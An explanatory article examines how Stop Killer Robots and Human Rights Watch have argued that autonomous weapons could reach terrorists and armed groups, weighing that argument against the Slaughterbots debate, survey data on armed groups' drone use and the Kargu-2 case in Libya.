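# Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the spread of autonomous weapons to non-state actors

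## What the campaign groups have said about terrorists and armed groups

Once activated, an autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has pressed governments since 2012 for an international treaty on such weapons. Its members object mainly on legal and moral grounds, arguing that machines cannot apply the laws of war, that nobody would answer for the machines' mistakes, and that no machine should decide whether a person dies. Some members also argue that once states produce these weapons cheaply and in bulk, the weapons could reach non-state actors (any armed user that isn't a government, such as a terrorist group, an insurgent force, a criminal gang or a lone attacker), and that only a binding treaty can prevent this.

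That argument combines a claim about proliferation, the spread of a weapon to users who did not have it before, with a claim about what a treaty can do. Someone could believe the first and doubt the second.

### The groups, the weapons and the talks

Human Rights Watch, one of the coalition's founders, investigates abuses around the world and lobbies governments to end them. It has worked on weapons for more than thirty years and helped lead the campaigns behind the treaties against antipersonnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it said it had published more than two dozen reports on autonomous weapons since 2012, most of them with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, where law students do research and advocacy alongside practising lawyers. Bonnie Docherty, who has held posts at both organisations, was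 the main author of the four long reports most relevant here, so a change of author doesn't explain the differences between them.

Human Rights Watch and six other organisations set up Stop Killer Robots in October 2012, and the coalition launched publicly in April 2013. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. According to its *About Us* page, the coalition now has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries. Its steering committee includes Amnesty International, the Dutch peace group PAX, the British weapons-policy group Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a body of scientists, ethicists, lawyers and roboticists. The campaign and Human Rights Watch have sometimes written different things about armed groups.

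The campaign groups object to a fairly specific kind of weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) describes a period after a person activates the system in which it can apply force to a target without anyone's direct approval. Sensor processing determines which object the system hits, and exactly when and where. With a remote-controlled drone, the operator makes those choices. The pilot of a US Predator or Reaper may be on the other side of the world but still decides whether to fire, so neither drone is an autonomous weapon.

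In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (November 2012), Docherty sorted robotic weapons by the human's role in the decision to fire. A human "in the loop" has to give the command to fire, a human "on the loop" can only override the weapon, and a weapon with its human "out of the loop" acts on its own. She called the last kind "fully autonomous weapons", the groups' usual term until about 2020. She also used the term for weapons whose supervisors have so little time to step in that their supervision is nominal. The campaign's standard is therefore "meaningful human control", which means that a person understands the weapon and decides when and where force is used, and against what.

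In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that such weapons did not yet exist. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) said that weapons with varying degrees of autonomy had existed for years, but had so far been limited in their targets and settings. Its examples included loitering munitions, which are one-way drones that stay in the air searching for a target, and missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome.

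Diplomats have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with protocols that restrict particular kinds of weapon. One protocol, from 1995, bans blinding lasers. In November 2013, 117 member states agreed to hold an experts' meeting on autonomous weapons the following May, and the talks have continued since. The CCW decides by consensus, so a few unwilling states can block agreement, and by 2024 Human Rights Watch had concluded that it "has run its course". In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to have the Secretary-General collect views on the weapons, so both Human Rights Watch and the campaign sent him submissions the next year.

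### From 2008 to 2014

The warning about terrorists is older than the campaign. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, gave it in February 2008 at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. He pointed out that robots were getting cheaper and that hobbyists could already buy ready-made components, so terrorists would not need much skill to produce autonomous weapons. He had in mind groups building the weapons themselves from civilian parts and software, whereas the later version of the argument starts with mass production by states. Self-building is harder to address with a treaty.

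Sharkey later co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and in 2012 he did a technical review of *Losing Humanity* for Human Rights Watch. Docherty quoted him repeatedly in the report, on sensors, proportionality and the British Taranis aircraft, but not on terrorists.

Human Rights Watch does not claim anywhere in *Losing Humanity* that armed groups would get hold of autonomous weapons. People often credit the terrorism argument to it, probably because it was the first major report on these weapons from a campaigning organisation.

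The case it does make has three parts. The first is the law of war, which requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military gain. Docherty's example is a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. She wrote that a human soldier could recognise that the mother was afraid and the children were playing, while a machine might identify one person charging and two people with weapons. The second is empathy. Soldiers sometimes hold their fire out of compassion even when the law would let them shoot, which robots can't do. The third is accountability, since it would be hard to punish a commander, programmer or manufacturer fairly for something the machine did that they couldn't foresee, and pointless to punish the machine.

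Terrorists are mentioned only in passing. The security scholar Armin Krishnan is quoted as saying that terrorists or insurgents could easily trick the robots, for instance by concealing their weapons. The law professor John McGinnis is quoted as hoping that robots might help civilisation "in its fight against terrorism". In both quotations, terrorists are the robots' opponents. The first sentence of the summary uses the word "proliferation" to refer to the growing number of robotic weapons on the battlefield.

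In 2012, the abusers Human Rights Watch feared were autocrats. Docherty wrote that even hardened troops may refuse to fire on their own people, and that a ruler with autonomous weapons would no longer have to worry about that. This is also an argument about weapons in the wrong hands, which may be part of the reason readers remember the report as warning about terrorists. But autocrats have treasuries and armies and can buy or build weapons as other governments do, so the argument doesn't depend on weapons leaving state control.

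The omission makes some sense in the context of 2012. Human Rights Watch cited experts who thought fully autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away. The US Department of Defense was spending about $6 billion a year on unmanned systems, and South Korea's sentry robots on the border with the North cost $200,000 each. Docherty expected the United States, Israel and European countries to field autonomous weapons first, and noted that those countries had recently been fighting mostly insurgencies. Insurgents were therefore easier to imagine as targets of the weapons than as owners, since they would be likely to own them only if the weapons became cheap and plentiful. The groups' reports raised that possibility later.

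It is hard to pin down exactly when the campaign groups began to argue that autonomous weapons could spread to terrorists and armed groups. At its launch in April 2013, the campaign called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, from May 2014, comes a little closer to the argument. It is about policing and human rights, and it again raises the prospect of an autocrat, this time one who turns autonomous weapons on protesters. It mentions counter-terrorism only as something governments might use the weapons for. But in the conclusion, Docherty wrote that a ban would "help prevent an arms race, block proliferation", and stop development before countries had invested too much to give the weapons up. She didn't say proliferation to whom, and the rest of the sentence is about countries. In support, she cited *The Need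 for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which Human Rights Watch and the clinic had published in November 2013.

In May 2014 the two organisations published another paper, *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots*, which went through critics' objections to a ban. Their big 2016 report is an expanded update of it. The argument about armed groups may have first appeared in either of those papers. It is certain only that they had not made the argument in November 2012 and had stated it in full by December 2016.

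### From 2016 onwards

In *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch (2016) rebutted sixteen contentions from critics of a ban. Three of the rebuttals mention non-state armed groups. Human Rights Watch told critics who thought existing law sufficient that a treaty against development and production would keep the weapons from "states or non-state actors with little regard for international humanitarian law". It told those who preferred regulation that regulated weapons can still end up with "repressive regimes or non-state armed groups". In the third rebuttal, it thought the stigma, or disgrace, that a ban attaches to a weapon might influence even armed groups outside the treaty.

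The report has one chapter on the dangers of the weapons and another on why a ban is better than the alternatives. All three passages are in the second. In the chapter on dangers, the section on an arms race names only states, and its extract from a 2015 open letter by AI researchers ends one sentence before the signatories mention terrorists. So Human Rights Watch used the spread to armed groups mainly as a reason to prefer a ban over rules of use, and did not list it as a danger in its own right.

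Human Rights Watch wrote of "non-state actors" and "non-state armed groups", and each time mentioned them alongside states that behave badly. It was worried about any owner who ignores the law. That includes terrorists, but the popular version of the claim, in which terrorists are the main worry, is narrower and more dramatic than anything in the report.

Human Rights Watch gave the argument less space eight years later, in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. The submission discussed the laws of war first, then accountability, public conscience, human rights and dignity, and finally security. Part of one sentence on security listed the threat of the weapons reaching "states or non-state actors with no regard for international law", between the risk of an arms race and a lower threshold for war. The footnote cited the 2016 report. The submission gave no examples, although armed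 groups had been flying remote-controlled drones for years and Human Rights Watch could have cited some of this use in support.

The campaign's own submission of the same year doesn't mention non-state actors. Stop Killer Robots discussed security only in terms of governments, warning that Russia and the United States were already competing for military advantage through these technologies. The omission may not mean much, since the document is short and mostly about what a treaty should contain. But it does cover racial bias in training data, border control and Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza (which, as the campaign noted, is not an autonomous weapon).

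Stop Killer Robots makes a clearer statement on its website. *Military and killer robots*, an undated page for soldiers and veterans, says in a list of questions and answers that autonomous weapons might be much cheaper and easier to make than "other weapons of mass destruction", and that scientists have warned that mass production is possible. Without regulation, it adds, there is a risk that "non-state actors or individuals along with states" will acquire and use them. This goes further than Human Rights Watch by including individuals among the possible owners and by putting autonomous weapons in the same class as nuclear, chemical and biological arms. The wording is still cautious, and the passage comes at the end of an answer that begins with the ability to target people by race, gender or style of dress.

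Elsewhere on that page, Stop Killer Robots also warns that hackers could take over an autonomous weapon and turn it on someone. It mentions guerrillas and insurgents too, but as in 2012, they appear as targets, whom a machine would struggle to tell from civilians.

The latest of the long reports, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, returns to focusing almost entirely on governments. Human Rights Watch built it around six obligations and principles of human rights law: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and remedy. The summary's only mention of security threats is one word in a list. When Docherty considered the weapons falling into the wrong hands, she meant those of "an abusive government" facing protesters. Terrorism appears as a justification that states might give, and she cited the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, who expects governments to use the weapons in counter-terrorism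 in ways that violate the rights of people of color and of civilians in Muslim communities. Human Rights Watch mentions the spread to non-state actors only once, without developing the point, in an appendix that summarises UN documents. There it notes that Morris Tidball-Binz, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, discussed in April 2024 how such proliferation could make the human rights problems worse.

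### How much the argument counts for

Going by these documents, the groups treat the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups as a supporting argument, and a fairly minor one. The 2014 and 2025 reports are weaker evidence of this because they are about human rights law, which primarily binds governments, and a chapter on terrorists would have been out of place in either. The general statements of the case are a better guide. The argument is missing from *Losing Humanity* and from the campaign's submission, and none of the sixteen rebuttals Human Rights Watch published in 2016 is devoted to it.

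The groups' moral objections apply however few armies own the weapons and however well those armies behave. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, even where a human keeps meaningful control, on the ground that they reduce people to objects. Human Rights Watch holds that the objection based on dignity would still apply if the machines never made an error. The proliferation argument, by contrast, depends on prices and black markets, and events could prove it wrong. Refuting it would leave most of the groups' case intact. Equally, the moral case, however convincing, is not evidence of whether insurgents will get the weapons.

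The legal objection is more closely connected to the concern about armed groups. If Human Rights Watch is right that autonomous weapons can't reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, a law-abiding army has a strong reason not to use them, but that would hardly deter a group that sets out to kill civilians. A weapon could therefore be too crude for lawful use and still be good enough for a terrorist, so slow progress on the technical problems Docherty described in 2012 is less reassuring about armed groups than about armies.

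The argument may also have a practical use that the word counts don't measure. Officers who aren't persuaded by arguments about dignity may still care about facing the same weapon themselves, and the campaign makes this point most directly on its page for military readers. That page includes an open letter by John MacBride, a retired lieutenant colonel. MacBride grants that autonomous weapons might save soldiers' lives if the enemy had nothing similar, "but if one side has them so does another". He doesn't say whether the other side is an army or an insurgency.

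## The reasoning from mass production to terrorist use

Human Rights Watch gave most of the reasoning in 2016, in the eighth of its sixteen rebuttals in *Making the Case*. Critics had argued that a ban would deprive armies of a military advantage. Human Rights Watch answered that the advantage would be "short lived", because other countries would get the technology too, costs would fall and the weapons would be mass-produced. It took the prediction of mass production from an open letter that AI researchers presented at a major AI conference in 2015. More than 3,000 AI and robotics experts had signed the letter, and Fan (2017), in *The War on "Killer Robots"*, counted more than 20,000 signatories by November 2016, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

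Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. A major military power builds autonomous weapons.
2. Its rivals build them too, so as not to fall behind. The signatories called an arms race "virtually inevitable" at this point.
3. Costs fall as the technology matures.
4. Nothing scarce holds production back. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, whereas autonomous weapons need "no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials".
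5. Every significant military power mass-produces the weapons, and stocks grow. The weapons become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
6. Some of the stock leaks to the black market, where terrorists and warlords can buy it.

Step 6 is in the letter but not in Human Rights Watch's extract from it.

Step 4 is the most solid. Step 2 is a forecast about governments, but a fairly safe one, since Human Rights Watch could already cite senior officers who worried about other countries' progress. The conclusion about terrorists depends entirely on step 6, which has the least support. The signatories named the black market without explaining how the weapons would get there, and relied on the comparison with the Kalashnikov to persuade readers.

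Two of them explained the comparison in Business Insider's *Here's the real reason researchers issued a dire warning about weapons*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that warlords and guerrillas use Kalashnikovs to terrorise people, and that governments use them to oppress their own citizens. Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, thought people could make crude copies of autonomous weapons cheaply and smuggle them easily.

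The rifle is a good comparison for price and portability. But a Kalashnikov works for decades with little more than cleaning and ammunition, while an autonomous weapon also needs working batteries, sensors and software. Its maker could also build in a lock that a thief would have to break, though Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that armed groups might "alter or override any programming" meant to restrain the weapons. The comparison also understates the danger, because an autonomous weapon doesn't need somebody to hold it, so a group of ten could use far more of them than it could rifles.

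### Three routes to an armed group

A non-state actor could get an autonomous weapon in three ways. A government could give or sell it one (state supply). The group could steal or capture one from a state's stocks, or buy one that someone else had stolen or captured (diversion). It could also make its own (self-building).

The argument from mass production is mainly about state supply and diversion. Both get easier as stocks grow, because a government with plenty of weapons can spare some for its allies and will find it harder to keep track of the rest. A group that builds its own weapons doesn't need a state to have them first, though an arms race might still help it by making parts cheaper. The World Economic Forum (2022) published a warning that open-source AI could turn civilian drones into autonomous weapons, and that there would be no practical way to stop the code from spreading.

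Non-state actors may also be most likely to get autonomous weapons by building them. Paul O'Neill, Sam Cranny-Evans and Sarah Ashbridge sorted the weapons into home-made ones, off-the-shelf military ones and "boutique" ones that only the wealthiest states can afford (*Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, Royal United Services Institute, February 2024). They considered home-made weapons the biggest proliferation risk, especially for non-state actors, who can already get the parts, software and expertise. Such weapons are often fragile, and one alone would pose little threat to a modern army. Off-the-shelf military systems could do more harm and were also spreading rapidly to anyone with enough money, including armed groups. The argument from mass production therefore largely misses the weapons that are easiest to get, although it covers the more dangerous off-the-shelf ones.

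RUSI added a condition that the open letter lacks, which is that a weapon spreads only if it gives its new owner some advantage over the alternatives. In 2024, the three researchers thought that advanced conventional weapons often still had an advantage over both home-made and off-the-shelf autonomous ones, though they expected this might change.

### What autonomy adds to a cheap drone

Armed groups already fly remote-controlled drones, so it's fair to ask what they would gain from autonomous ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives two limits on remote-controlled weapons that autonomous weapons could overcome: they need human operators, and an enemy can jam them. The first matters more for the argument about terrorists. According to the Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped*, the harm an attacker can do with autonomous weapons depends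 only on how many weapons the attacker has, and not on how many people there are to operate them. (The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and it published the 2015 letter.)

Suppose, for illustration, that a group has ten trained pilots and 1,000 armed drones. If each pilot flies one drone at a time, ten drones can attack at once. Using all 1,000 would take a hundred rounds, or more than 33 hours at twenty minutes a round, which gives the police and the army a long time to respond. The group would need 1,000 pilots to send them all at once, and a plot with that many members is hard to keep secret. But if the drones find their own targets and one person can launch a hundred of them, the same ten people can send all 1,000 at once.

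The number of drones a group can use in one attack is therefore limited by both how many it has and how many its members can control at once. Under remote control, the number of members is usually the limit. With autonomy, the limit is the number of drones, so ten people with twelve drones would gain very little from it. This is why the argument also depends on mass production.

The gain also depends on the target. A drone can fly to map coordinates entered in advance without selecting anything from sensor data, so a group that wants to hit a building can launch many drones at once without using autonomous weapons. Autonomy helps when the targets are people or vehicles whose position the attacker doesn't know beforehand.

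Because these weapons can be used at scale, some analysts class them as weapons of mass destruction. Zachary Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argued that armed and fully autonomous swarms qualify because they can exceed any casualty threshold. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in a War on the Rocks article on terrorism, imagined a million killer drones leaving the back of a single truck. A swarm that large could cause mass casualties, but the argument assumes that somebody has a million drones.

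### "Slaughterbots"

Russell took up the subject when Human Rights Watch asked him to support the campaign. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) recalled that he began with "the standard policy script": dozens of presentations (several at the UN), hundreds of interviews and media events, and a delegation of scientists to the White House. When that was not enough, he tried a petition and a short film.

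Russell and the Future of Life Institute released the film *Slaughterbots* on 12 November 2017, and that month the campaign showed it at an event during the CCW meeting in Geneva. It opens with a chief executive on stage, presenting a tiny drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. The drone performs some tricks and then destroys a mannequin's head (Crowder, 2017). The executive says that a $25 million order would be enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. At the end, Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that the film combines technologies that already exist. The film had drawn more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to *Drone Swarms*, a study for the US government.

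The film never identifies the attackers, so it leaves open how they got the drones, which is step 6 of the argument. It goes straight from the sales pitch to the massacre. The Future of Life Institute made a sequel in 2021 and announced a panel discussion of it with Russell, Tegmark and the campaign's Richard Moyes (Future of Life Institute, 2021).

### Scharre's objections and the replies

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had led the Pentagon working group behind the US policy on autonomy in weapons. He attacked the film in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. He granted that the film "works great" as propaganda but said it "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He called four of its assumptions "questionable, at best", as Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University who agreed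 with him, reported in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018).

Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, with Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute. They mainly argued that autonomous weapons can become "scalable weapons of mass destruction", because a few people can launch as many as they have. This argument is a much better reply to some of Scharre's objections than to others.

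Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. Russell argued that autonomous weapons can cause mass destruction whatever the buyer intended, "because you can launch as many as you want". This answers part of the objection, since an army might buy thousands of small autonomous weapons for ordinary fighting, and whoever stole them could use them for a massacre. But it doesn't explain why any army would buy millions. Three years after the film, a critic in the online discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* observed that nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, and took this as a sign that they were harder to make, or less useful, than the film implied. Felix Choussat restated the film's warning in July 2026, in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, but granted that most states lack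 a motive to build drones for mass killing.

Scharre wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and ensnare small drones, and that the ones in the film "could be defeated by something as simple as chicken wire". A contributor to the legal and security site Lawfare was less confident, and thought that such weapons would be easy to mass-produce and that people had only a limited ability to defend themselves. Choussat argues that today's defences exploit weaknesses such as a drone's dependence on a human pilot or on satellite navigation, and that the drones that have done so much damage in recent wars are the few that got past them. Autonomy removes the pilot's signal, which leaves less to jam, but it doesn't make nets any less effective.

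Scharre seems right that the unstoppable drone is fiction. However, a defence that stops 95 per cent of drones still lets through fifty out of a thousand, and chicken wire can protect a building whose owner expects an attack but not the people in the street outside. The exchange doesn't settle whether such defences would be enough, and the answer is probably different for a barracks and a market.

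Scharre also rejected the assumption that governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists. The obvious reply is to compare autonomous weapons with the Kalashnikov, though the comparison is only as good as the resemblance between the two. Armed groups have huge numbers of state-made rifles and almost no fighter jets, and a small, cheap drone is closer to the rifle. Scharre's objection also doesn't cover governments that supply armed groups deliberately. A reader commenting on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* pointed out that Iran already supplies Hezbollah with drones.

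Scharre's remaining doubt was whether terrorists could carry out large, coordinated attacks at all. The point about scale is strongest against this doubt, because the software takes over much of the coordination that would otherwise need trained people. But a group would still have to buy, store, move and launch thousands of weapons without anyone noticing, and it would have to want to attack this way. Another reader of Choussat's article argued that terrorists in the style of Islamic State like truck attacks and stabbings because they are simple.

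In a second article, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that non-state actors would launch larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually with swarms. He still thought these attacks were unlikely to be large enough to justify talk of mass destruction.

The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. In his first article, Scharre wrote that nothing could keep the technology for crude autonomous weapons away from would-be terrorists, any more than it could keep cars from people who want to drive them into crowds. Scharre, the film's best-known critic, therefore accepts that terrorists will get autonomous weapons by building their own. He disputes that they will get enough for mass destruction, and that a ban would help. At the start of his second article, which CNAS also published, he wrote that he and Russell's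 group agreed on what was technically feasible, and that their differences had at least as much to do with politics and "how human institutions react to technology".

### The complaint from Geneva

In *Sending Up a Flare*, an August 2024 research brief from the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian and human rights law, Leif Monnett found that international talks had given proliferation too little attention. When diplomats do discuss it, he complained, they treat it almost entirely as a problem of terrorists and neglect the weapons' use against civil society, such as protesters, journalists and activists.

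Six years earlier, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP 2018) had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the discussion had largely been limited to states and the international community had been "painfully slow" to consider non-state actors. Both accounts may have been accurate when written, or diplomats may mention terrorists often but do little about them.

The difference matters for policy. GCSP proposed export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their rules on selling arms and sensitive technology. These controls might keep autonomous weapons from terrorist groups, but they would not protect protesters whose own government makes the weapons. Monnett's criticism applies less to Human Rights Watch than to the diplomats, because Human Rights Watch has warned about autocrats from the start. Most people remember the film as being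 about terrorists, but some of its victims are student activists, and the killers could just as well be working for a government.

### What a scenario can establish

A scenario can show that an outcome is physically possible and what else would have to be true for it to happen. The point about scale, that the number of attackers no longer limits the number of weapons they can use, is secure because it follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon.

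The reasoning can't show how likely the outcome is, and a chain of plausible steps tends to seem more likely than it is. If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before (another invented number), the chance of all six would be about 26 per cent. The real figure could well be higher, because terrorists could build the weapons themselves without any of these steps. It could also be lower, because the chain ends with terrorists owning some autonomous weapons, while the film's scenario requires them to own thousands and to prefer them to attacking with a truck.

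The scenario depends on whether armed groups want autonomous weapons and how they would get them. Their past use of commercial drones provides a way to check this, and it is extensive enough that CTC Sentinel (2025), West Point's journal on terrorism, calls small drones a "rapidly growing terrorist threat".

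## What armed groups have done with drones and autonomy

Armed groups took up drones slowly at first and then very quickly. In 2020 the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions reported that at least 20 of them had drones, and a later academic review put the number at 65. Both figures appear in the *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) by the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) and Conflict Armament Research, which sends investigators into war zones to trace the origins of weapons. In *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, counted 469 non-state groups that had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025.

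The jump from 65 to 469 may partly reflect different ways of counting, since ACLED includes militias and gangs. But ACLED found exponential growth within its own data. Counts of attacks also vary, but the trend is much more reliable than any single figure. In Colombia, according to The Guardian, ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded 61 and 333.

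### Six users of armed drones

Islamic State was one of the first groups to use drones in large numbers. In Iraq and Syria it used them to carry out attacks and to guide vehicle bombs. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, have carried out the longest-range drone attacks, including one on Abu Dhabi in 2022.

Mexican cartels started using drones for smuggling in the early 2010s. They now routinely attack rivals and the police with them, according to Matilde Gamba's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026), an article published by GNET, a research network on extremists' use of technology. The article also cites growing evidence that cartel members study tactics from Ukraine online and may be seeking combat experience there.

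Armed groups' drone attacks in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, began in September 2023, when JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, dropped two bombs from a quadcopter on a rival militia in central Mali. Neither exploded. JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks by mid-November 2026, according to ACLED data published in the Reuters article *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). A spokesman for JNIM's separatist ally, the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), told Reuters that Ukrainians trained its fighters on a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, and that its drone unit first attacked Malian and Russian forces about ten months later.

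Ukraine's government rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the region. But in September 2026 CNN reported that about fifteen Ukrainian drone specialists were working with the FLA. In allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), Sergey Eledinov doubted that so few people could change the character of the fighting.

Since the 2021 military coup, Myanmar's resistance groups have used drones more than almost anyone else. ACLED (2025) counts all the strikes on one place in one day as a single event and leaves out strikes during ground battles, so its total for these groups is probably too low. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group fighting the army, get drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to ACLED findings reported in *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (The Independent, 2026). The Emirates deny arming the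 RSF.

| User | Date | Weapon | Main route | Did a person choose the target? | Attacks or harm recorded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, Iraq and Syria | Sept 2016 to Feb 2018 | Converted civilian and home-made drones | Self-building | Presumably | 338 reported uses, 262 of them offensive | UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research |
| Houthis, attack on Abu Dhabi | 2022 | Long-range attack drones | State supply and self-building | Presumably, before launch | Several workers killed, three fuel tankers hit | UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research |
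| JNIM and FLA, Sahel | 2023 to Nov 2026 | Converted civilian drones | Self-building, with foreign training for the FLA | Yes, remote pilots | 235 attacks | Corey-Boulet and colleagues |
| Resistance groups, Myanmar | Dec 2021 to mid-2025 | Converted civilian and home-made drones | Self-building | Presumably | More than 2,100 strike events | ACLED |
| Cartels, Mexico | About 2022 onwards | Converted civilian drones | Self-building | Presumably | No overall count | GNET |
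| RSF, Sudan | 2025 | Foreign-supplied drones | State supply | Presumably | 2,670 people killed by drones on all sides | The Independent |

"Presumably" means that the drones are of a kind that people normally steer or send to a fixed point, and that nobody has credibly reported otherwise.

Most of these attacks are small, and Islamic State's West African branch has used attack drones only 15 times since 2024. Scharre predicted in 2018 that armed groups would eventually use swarms. That year Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian Islamist group, sent several drones at a military base together, in what UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research called a rudimentary swarm. But when the two organizations surveyed governments in 2022 and 2023, swarm attacks were still among the least reported uses of drones.

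### How the groups got their drones

In the same survey, UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research asked how armed groups had acquired drones or tried to. Twenty-one governments answered, and most named more than one way:

- commercial purchase: 14
- smuggling across borders: 11
- manufacture or modification by the group: 10
- supply by a state: 8
- theft or loss from lawful owners, public or private: 5
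- capture or loss during military or police operations: 4

The first and third count as self-building, since a group that buys a civilian drone still has to turn it into a weapon. The last two count as diversion. Smuggling could be part of any route. Yemen's government said it had seized 548 propellers in April 2022 and 100 engines in January 2023 that were meant for the Houthis, which suggests that the group assembles at least some of its own drones.

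This evidence supports the critics more than the campaign. The 2015 open letter, which Human Rights Watch relied on, predicted that weapons would move from state production to the black market, which is close to the route governments reported least.

The survey has serious weaknesses, though. Governments volunteered for it, nobody checked their answers, and the answers could include failed attempts and unarmed drones. It also counts governments rather than weapons, so a government that has seen one gang buy a hobby drone counts as much in the first line as a government facing an arsenal from a foreign sponsor does in the fourth.

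Some of the most destructive armed groups using drones have had a state behind them, including Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) and the Houthis. UN investigators and Western governments have long accused Iran of supplying the Houthis with drone technology. About nine armed groups in Africa have acquired military-grade drones, according to *Drones*, an article from the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa.

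The campaign could also fairly reply that states have barely begun to produce autonomous weapons, so few could have leaked to armed groups. Small remote-controlled drones offer a partial test of whether such leaks happen. Armies in Ukraine have used these drones in enormous numbers since 2023, but the clearest transfer from that war to Mali has been training. Reuters could not establish where the groups in the Sahel got their drones, but experts told its reporters that the groups had bought commercial models, smuggled them into the desert and refitted them.

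Training doesn't fit any of the three routes well, and it may matter as much as the hardware. Chávez and Swed, whom UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research cite, found that ties to another group that already uses drones are the best predictor of whether a violent group takes them up. UN experts reported in 2025 that Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its affiliates in West Africa. In Somalia, al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State are working with the Houthis to develop their own drones, according to ADF Magazine. Software for choosing targets would be even easier to pass on than a skill, because nobody would have to travel.

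Armed groups that build their own drones still have to buy the parts. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, attributed the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial components, openly available knowledge, networks for sharing it and improvised production. China then helped Myanmar's army block the supply routes across the border. According to *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific*, from the Ukrainian human rights organisation ZMINA, a drone that had cost $500 to build now costs $6,000, the resistance can't buy batteries, and its use of drones is falling.

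### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the UN-recognised Government of National Accord launched an offensive from Tripoli against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya described the fighting in its final report, sent to the Security Council with a *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021).

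The Panel wrote that either unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons, a group in which it put the Turkish-made Kargu-2 along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. Al-Monitor (2021) noted that the Turkish state owns its maker, STM.

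Government forces used the weapon, then, and the Panel wrote that Turkey had introduced the advanced technology that decided the campaign. Haftar's men, whom the Panel called armed groups, were the targets. Even on the most dramatic reading, this is one government supplying another, and it isn't a case of a non-state actor using an autonomous weapon. (The line is blurrier than it sounds, because much of the Tripoli government's strength came from allied militias.)

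It is also unclear whether the Kargu-2 attacked anyone autonomously. The Panel wrote that remote-controlled aircraft "or" autonomous weapons hunted the targets, so the aircraft may have done it alone. It also wrote that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack" without a connection, but this describes only what they could do, and a person can also steer a Kargu-2 manually. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) noted that nobody knew whether it had killed any soldiers.

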